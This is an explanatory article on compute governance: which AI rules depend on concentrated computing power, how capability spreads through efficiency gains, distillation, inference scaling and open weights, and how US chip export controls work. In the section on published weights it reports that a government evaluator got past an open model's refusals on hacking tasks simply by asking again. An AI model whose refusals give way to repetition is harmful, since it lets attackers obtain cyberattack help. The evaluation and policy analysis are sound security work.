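# Which AI governance measures depend on concentrated computing power, and which still work once capability spreads

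## What it means for a rule to depend on concentrated computing power

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, needed to build and run it. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and both the United States and the European Union later wrote rules for AI models whose training takes more than a stated amount of computation. Such measures depend on compute concentration, meaning that a few companies and countries make, own or can afford most of the world's advanced AI hardware. Other measures, such as a duty to report a serious accident, do not involve hardware. This difference matters because the compute required for a given ability falls every year, so abilities once limited to a handful of companies spread to many more actors. Some rules continue to work much better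 than others as this spread, called diffusion, takes place.

### Training, running and renting

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training, in which software runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training for particular tasks, called fine-tuning, usually takes far less time and far fewer chips. The finished weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other.

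People measure compute in two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses, such as 10^25 FLOP. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow machine can still complete a large training run if it has enough time, so a limit on chip speed and a limit on the size of training runs restrict different things.

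Running a finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the inputs to AI development, finds in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. For regulation, the compute needed to run a single copy matters more than the total, because someone who has the weights can run the model on perhaps a few dozen chips, even if they never had the means to train it.

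Unless someone steals the weights, the developer decides whether outsiders get them. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Models released this way have open weights, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

The chips sit in data centres, some of them very large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment; the city of San Diego draws around 800 megawatts on average. Most AI developers rent such capacity from cloud companies and reach it over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute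 at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data do not capture every owner. Ownership of compute became more concentrated over this period even as capability spread.

### A short supply chain

Very few companies can supply the logic, memory or packaging that an advanced AI chip needs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC holds about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic, the part that calculates, according to Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic. TSMC then joins the two in a process called advanced packaging. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which is the main reason a new company or a well-funded government cannot quickly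 build a second supply chain.

AI dominates demand for some chip components but not others. Four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into products such as phones and personal computers. An AI chip designer short of logic could therefore outbid a phone maker, while one short of memory could outbid only its direct rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes customers reportedly offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including ASML machines. A restriction on high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, while one on advanced logic in general would also affect many other products.

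### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using concentrated computing power to govern AI. The paper, written by nineteen people from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argues that four properties of compute make it easier to govern than any other input to AI.

Concentrated computing power is detectable because a large cluster of chips needs a building, a grid connection and cooling. A regulator can therefore learn who might be training an advanced model without relying on the company's own account. Even without the power to inspect sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used satellite images and permits to document 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. That left more than half unaccounted for, and sites below about 100 megawatts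 are harder to find. Satellite images also don't show what a data centre's chips are being used for, since one centre can serve many customers and purposes at once.

Computing power is excludable. A chip has finite capacity, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it, if necessary by shutting it off. This gives regulators a way to deny access, because a seller can decline an order and a cloud company can close an account.

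Computing power can be measured, unlike people's skill, which has no agreed unit. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and a developer can work out the FLOP of a training run before starting it. A law can therefore set a numerical threshold, and companies can know in advance whether they will cross it.

Computing power has few suppliers. A government that can regulate them reaches nearly the whole market, and a buyer they refuse has almost nowhere else to get it.

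Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supplier concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

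The last row describes a model whose weights only its developer holds. Few firms can produce such a model, and a firm can restrict access to the weights. Once somebody has published or stolen them, anyone with a copy can supply others, and no one can stop the next person from getting one. The same is true of published knowledge. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Knowledge in general circulation and copied weights therefore lack all four properties.

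Copied weights are the harder of the two for a regulator to handle. The same paper compares AI training with uranium enrichment, which also passes a scarce physical input through large, conspicuous plants, but it acknowledges that the comparison fails when weights are copied. Someone who obtains the design of a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium, while someone who obtains a model's weights has the product of the whole process and can skip the training that the controls regulate.

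In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) uses "Big Compute" for the assumptions that most AI regulation had relied on until then: that capable models need vast, visible clusters, that few companies can therefore build them, and that those companies will not give the models away because doing so would be ruinous. The last assumption was already doubtful when Kembery wrote, since Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models the year before. The first two are matters of degree and can hold for the newest models but not for last year's.

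### Three questions and three verdicts

How far a given measure depends on concentration comes out in the answers to three questions.

1. What does the measure take hold of: a chip, a data centre, a model, a firm, an event or a practice?
2. What happens to its coverage when the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold?
3. Whose cooperation does it need?

A tenfold drop in the computing power needed for a given capability is a realistic test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that better algorithms halve the requirement every nine months. At that pace, they alone would produce a tenfold drop in about two and a half years.

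Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training. Sastry and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips finish the training in about 39 days. By the paper's figures for power and rental prices, they draw some 130 megawatts before cooling and cost around $520 million. If the compute required falls tenfold, 10,000 chips can finish in the same time, drawing 13 megawatts and costing $52 million. The chips are as easy to count and withhold as before, but the site is now well below the size that outside researchers can readily find, many more organisations can afford the training, and a smuggler has a tenth as many chips to move.

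When training becomes more efficient, a leading company with 100,000 chips still uses all of them to train a better model. Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models, the most capable ones will probably come from a small number of actors whom compute-based rules can reach. A rule aimed at the leading developers can therefore remain effective while a rule aimed at everyone whose models have a particular ability becomes less so. Which rule matters more depends on the harm. Whose models are most capable matters a lot for military or economic advantage. But if the concern is a model that can help an amateur produce a pathogen, the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, whether or not better models exist.

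Concentrated computing power also makes it easier to secure cooperation. Every measure needs someone to carry it out, whether a chip maker, a cloud company, a developer or a foreign government, and a few large firms with much to lose are easier to enlist than thousands of small ones.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A measure loses force if, once capability spreads, it no longer reaches the people it was meant to reach. It keeps force over only the most advanced developers if they still need what it controls and those behind them no longer do. It keeps its value regardless of spread if what it accomplishes is worth having however many actors have the capability. A measure in this third group may not cover everyone, but a security standard that half of all developers ignore still protects the other half. The same measure can also get different verdicts for different purposes. For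 example, a control may fail to keep an ability from a rival state but still delay that state's next model.

A measure that doesn't mention compute can still depend on concentration if it relies on there being few firms to regulate. Kembery counts this among the attractions of Big Compute, since high costs limit the number of frontier developers and so reduce the regulator's workload. An agency that supervises five companies can read every safety plan and call its author, but with the same powers over five hundred companies it could check only a sample.

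### A chip licence and a duty to report a breach

A rule that requires a company to obtain a licence before shipping an advanced chip to certain countries depends on all four properties: officials can define the chip by its measured performance, the exporter can withhold it, the data centre that houses it is hard to hide, and the buyer has no rival maker to turn to. The rule needs the cooperation of chip designers, manufacturers and resellers, and of the other governments whose companies belong to the supply chain. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold, the licence still covers the same chips, but blocking each one matters less, because a buyer can reach that capability with a tenth of the hardware, pieced together from older chips, smuggled chips and rented computing time. A buyer who wants to match the newest models still needs chips in quantities that are difficult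 to acquire quietly. The licence therefore becomes less effective at restricting a fixed capability, but it still makes the frontier harder to reach as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. Every refusal, however, gives the refused country another reason to build its own supply chain, which would reduce that concentration.

Suppose AI developers must tell a public authority when an intruder has got into their systems or copied their weights. For this duty to work, the developer has to notice the intrusion and admit to it, and the authority has to be able to warn others who may be next. None of this depends on how many FLOP the stolen model took to train. When the compute requirement falls tenfold, more organisations hold something worth stealing, and a warning from one of them is useful to more of the others. The duty remains useful, except where weights are already public, because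 downloading them is not a breach and there is nothing to report.

Even a duty to report the theft of a model can depend on concentrated computing power, depending on how the law is drafted. If the law binds only developers above a FLOP threshold, it will cover fewer of them as fewer need that much compute, and a smaller company with an equally dangerous model does not have to report a theft. If it binds everyone who holds such a model, the authority has to be ready for reports from companies it has never heard of, some of which will have no security staff to notice a theft.

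## How capability spreads, and how fast

A company that could never have paid to train last year's best model can match its capability in four ways. It can train a model with better methods (algorithmic efficiency), train one on a stronger model's answers (distillation), let a weaker model work longer on each problem (inference scaling), or download a model that someone else has published (open weights). The first two usually lower the cost of both training and use. Inference scaling saves on training but makes use more expensive, and open weights spare the recipient the cost of training. These differences matter to regulators because a rule that counts training compute has no effect on cheap use, while a limit on chips still restricts anyone whose model is expensive to run.

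### Better methods

Researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by changing a model's architecture, choosing its training data more carefully or improving the training method. This usually lowers the cost of both training and running a model, because a smaller model that matches an older, larger one takes fewer operations to train and to run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image recognition model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of these falls, since the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two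 years between 2006 and 2021.

Some improvements reduce what a developer pays for the same model without changing the number of operations (FLOP). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, among these improvements, along with engineering that keeps fast chips busy, such as better ways of splitting work among them.

There is no settled figure for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a halving every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year, and Pilz and colleagues report the same rate for image classifiers between 2012 and 2022. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a yearly fall of about a factor of four in the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of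 2023, which includes the effect of cheaper chips. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much faster fall in the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached. One commenter found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall believable for the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests, but too high for catch-up progress in general.

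### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe the consequences with algebra. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b = f_h(i) operations at current hardware prices. With current algorithms, those operations yield a model with performance p = f_a(b). Performance therefore depends on investment as p = f_a(f_h(i)), or f_c(i) for short. Because hardware and algorithms both improve, f_c changes so that any given investment yields higher performance next year.

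On a graph of performance against spending, the curve therefore shifts left and up. It shifts left because a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). It shifts up because a given budget buys a better model, for the largest investor as well as the smallest (the performance effect).

If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP of training today and efficiency triples every year, a rate within the range of the lower estimates, the requirement falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three, a 27th of the original. At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assume, the cost drops from about $52 million to under $2 million, and about 370 H100 chips can do the 39-day training run that originally took 10,000. After the same three years, a leader with 100 times the original compute, 10^27 FLOP, can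 achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. A follower who still has 10^25 FLOP has by then passed the original capability, but remains behind the leader by the same factor of 100.

The result depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls. If it falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, the requirement after three years is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 60 a year, one H100 could finish the training in under two days after the same period, so either that pace doesn't last or it holds only for some kinds of test.

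Leaders also increase their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the leader in the example also tripled its training compute each year, it would end up with the equivalent of 7 × 10^29 starting-year FLOP.

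The advantage of a large budget can still shrink. Some tasks have a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer has little room to improve. In a contest such as trading, by contrast, a developer with even a slight lead can take most of the winnings. The algebra also assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency gains. In practice, leading companies keep some methods secret, which widens the gap, and some publish their models' weights, which lets others use the models without paying to train them.

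The two effects suggest that a large investor's model is likely to show a dangerous capability first, and that smaller actors will reach it later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the large investors can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and that governments and companies must use the delay before others catch up to prepare defences. They warn that superior models may not be enough for defence in fields that favour the attacker, possibly including biotechnology. Nobody can predict from the performance curve when a new danger will appear, because performance in their sense, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, improves smoothly, while the practical abilities that come with it can appear abruptly.

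### Learning from a stronger model

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. (In an older, stricter sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which outsiders usually cannot see in full.) When the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the student learns from solutions that the teacher's developer had to obtain through long trial and error. Distillation makes training cheaper, and the student is also cheaper to use if it is smaller than the teacher.

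Distillation does not require a vast amount of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and four distilled versions of it, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, show that how much ability survives depends on the size of the student model and on the subject.

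| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

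Even the smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but less than half of the teacher's science score. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but the compute needed for a given score on GPQA, a science benchmark, fell only severalfold. Epoch AI thinks the limited evidence suggests a severalfold saving across a broad range of abilities. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so it could have contributed at most a factor of six.

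Distillation also requires access to a stronger model, so it is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. A leading company can keep its best model to itself or limit it to chosen customers, and the United States and China are now in dispute over such access. Copying a model's answers doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. A developer who wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to build reinforcement learning environments and pay for the compute.

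### More computing at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better when it writes more of them. OpenAI showed this in 2024 with its o1 model, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the compute it spent on each question. A user can also run a model many times on one problem and keep the best attempt. Both methods are forms of inference scaling, which reduces the training needed for a given result but increases the compute needed for each use.

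Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which Ord rounds to the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the model would stay below it while performing like a model far above it.

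The 0.7 is roughly a midpoint. Earlier studies found that ten times more inference often improves results as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more training, and with those values the same model would land between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. Substituting inference for training also works much better for some tasks than for others. It helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and parts of mathematics, or where a person would need a long time to solve the problem. Many techniques also reach a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it, because raising the plateau takes research. Developers have been doing that research quickly, though, and OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

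When Ord wrote his essay, training runs seemed to have stalled at about the size of GPT-4's, and part of the essay explores a future in which nearly all growth in computing power goes into running models. Training runs have since grown too. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and, more speculatively, 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

Inference scaling weakens rules that count training compute but strengthens rules that restrict chips. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads open ones must still find the hardware to run the model, which is a bigger obstacle if it needs heavy inference. That hardware would be most of the total cost of running such a model at a scale close to that of leading companies. But it is harder to locate than training hardware, because inference can run in many smaller data centres, while a large training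 run works best in one.

How much protection this gives depends on how much an attacker needs to run the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out multi-step cyberattacks on simulated corporate networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A state that wants to run millions of agents needs data centres, but a criminal group can afford to try one attack whatever happens to the supply of chips.

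The amount of inference a capability requires can also fall. A developer can let a model think at length, keep the good answers and train a new model to produce them directly. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and the developers trained it to predict the result of that search without searching. They then repeated the cycle with the improved program. When this works for language models, a capability that is expensive to use at first can later appear in a cheap model, and the protection that the high price provided is lost.

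### Published weights

By releasing a model's weights openly, a single developer can give its capability to everyone with sufficient hardware. Recipients pay only for the hardware and electricity to run the model, while the other three channels still require some skill and investment from whoever wants the capability. The developer also gives up the means of stopping misuse. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

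Companies choose whether to publish their models, so the pace of publication does not follow any curve of technical progress. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to come later. Baidu had favoured closed models but moved towards open ones, citing DeepSeek's example. A forecast of how soon a capability will be downloadable therefore depends partly on predicting what a few companies will find profitable or what their governments will permit.

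### The falling price of an answer

The fastest of the measured declines is in the cost of use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on GPQA cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI o3 model in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

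This 13-fold figure does not fit the worked example above, which concerned training, because it measures a fall in price, and prices also move for commercial reasons. The decline is 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive. Other estimates are lower or depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

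Still, the direction is clear enough to qualify Ord's point about chips. When answers of a given quality become cheaper because they take less computation, the same hardware can produce more of them, and new chips add to the increase. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit on chips therefore restricts heavy use of the newest models for longer than it restricts use of last year's models.

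### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and finds that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and finds a similar gap on 3 December 2026, when the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the United States trails China in open-weight models.

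Other tests show longer lags. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Developers could not have trained on two of CAISI's tests, which may explain part of the difference, since a model tuned to public benchmarks scores better on them than on other tests. All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model became public. Companies may have had the same capability privately for some time before then, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably longer.

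Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the open-weight models of early and mid-2026 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Prediction* (2026), Dborin fitted a line to the gap on one popular index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had expected the line to mislead, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

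Most of the other evidence also suggests that the lag is persisting. Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. Raschka's figures for the lag on the day of release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, closed models improved sharply in April 2026. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the best open model at the long end of AISI's range, though on different tests. A continuing lag of roughly three to eight months, depending on the measure, fits the evidence better than one that is about to disappear.

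Even if open models stay a fixed number of months behind closed ones, any particular ability still spreads. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, while the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Dangerous abilities also spread this way. If a closed model first shows a dangerous cybersecurity ability in January, and open models lag by four to seven months in that field, defenders should expect a downloadable model with that ability between May and August.

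Capability spreads last to hardware that people own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. That estimate rests on general benchmarks, so it may overstate what small models can do, as the distillation scores do. But if the estimate is roughly right, controls on data-centre chips can delay private use of a given level of capability by months but not prevent it.

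### Whether firms with less compute can keep up

A lack of compute matters more at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concluded that firms in their position probably could not make up a tenfold gap through efficiency.

Developers with less compute could try to invent better methods, but that takes experiments, which need compute, and the richest companies also pay the highest salaries. They could also copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, and several firms followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models. But copiers need months to work out a method and train a model, during which the leader moves on, and leaders can copy published methods too. Only distillation,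 which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

A rough calculation shows how a large and lasting difference in compute can coexist with a short time lag. Suppose the leader's training compute and everyone's efficiency each roughly triple every year. The leader's effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, then grows about ninefold a year, and a follower with a tenth of it is about twelve and a half months behind. If distillation narrows the gap from tenfold to threefold, the lag falls to about six months, which is within the range that the benchmarks show.

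Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

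Whether the lag stays short depends largely on how the difference in compute changes. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The same month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. In its April analysis, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It considered the gap harder to predict after that, because China may smuggle or rent more chips and eventually make better ones. Leading companies can also run more copies of the best models on their own research. If that begins to speed up their work substantially, they could pull ahead even if the difference in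 compute stays the same.

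## US export controls on AI chips

US policy is one reason American developers have more compute than Chinese developers. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to ship the most capable AI chips to China. The chips covered, the countries covered and the chance of getting a licence have each changed several times since.

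### The performance line, the licence and the buyer

BIS sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can work out from a manufacturer's specifications. US regulations define it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula doubles the figure. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

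Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The same calculation for other chips, using their makers' published speeds, gives:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
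| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The main threshold for export controls has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since October 2023. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is just above it. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is well below it.

The exporter of a chip above the line must apply for a licence, and BIS decides under a published policy. An application under a "presumption of denial" will almost certainly fail, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh the particular sale. The policy depends on the destination and is strictest for Macau and Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also depends on who owns the buyer, because a Chinese company could otherwise order chips through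 a subsidiary in another country.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan by TSMC, but American law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to goods made abroad with US technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. Every factory that makes advanced chips uses American equipment, so the rule restricts Chinese chip designers as well as Chinese buyers. Huawei cannot have TSMC make its AI chips and has to rely on Chinese factories, whose manufacturing processes are several years behind TSMC's.

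### From the 2022 rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but could do the same arithmetic for AI. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of TPP per square millimetre of chip, to stop makers from avoiding the controls by selling several small, dense chips instead of one large one. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries where it feared buyers would pass chips on to China.

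In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. Companies in 18 allied countries could still buy fairly freely. Most other countries each got a quota of about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equivalent to some 50,000 H100s. The quota would have made it harder to route large numbers of chips through a third country. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

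The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the announcement created confusion about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever those companies were located. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing it too. For a year, some sellers were unsure whether they could lawfully ship to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. It also told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had, but did not define "bona fide". Earlier that month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal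 agencies for Congress, had found that BIS should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress before the policy could take effect. The office has no power to make BIS enforce its rules, and as of June BIS had not issued a replacement rule.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

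For each chip model, the exporter must show that China will receive no more than half the total processing performance that American customers have received since the model's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap stops growing once American customers move to newer chips. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

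An independent American laboratory must confirm the performance of every shipment, usually by testing a sample, and must do so in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore pass through American customs on their way to China. They incur a 25 per cent US tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Direct shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

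The remaining conditions concern how the chips are used. The exporter must report the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures, list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and confirm that no military user will get access. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application. Officials can check a chip's speed and count shipments, but they depend on the Chinese buyer to tell them who is logged in. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one.

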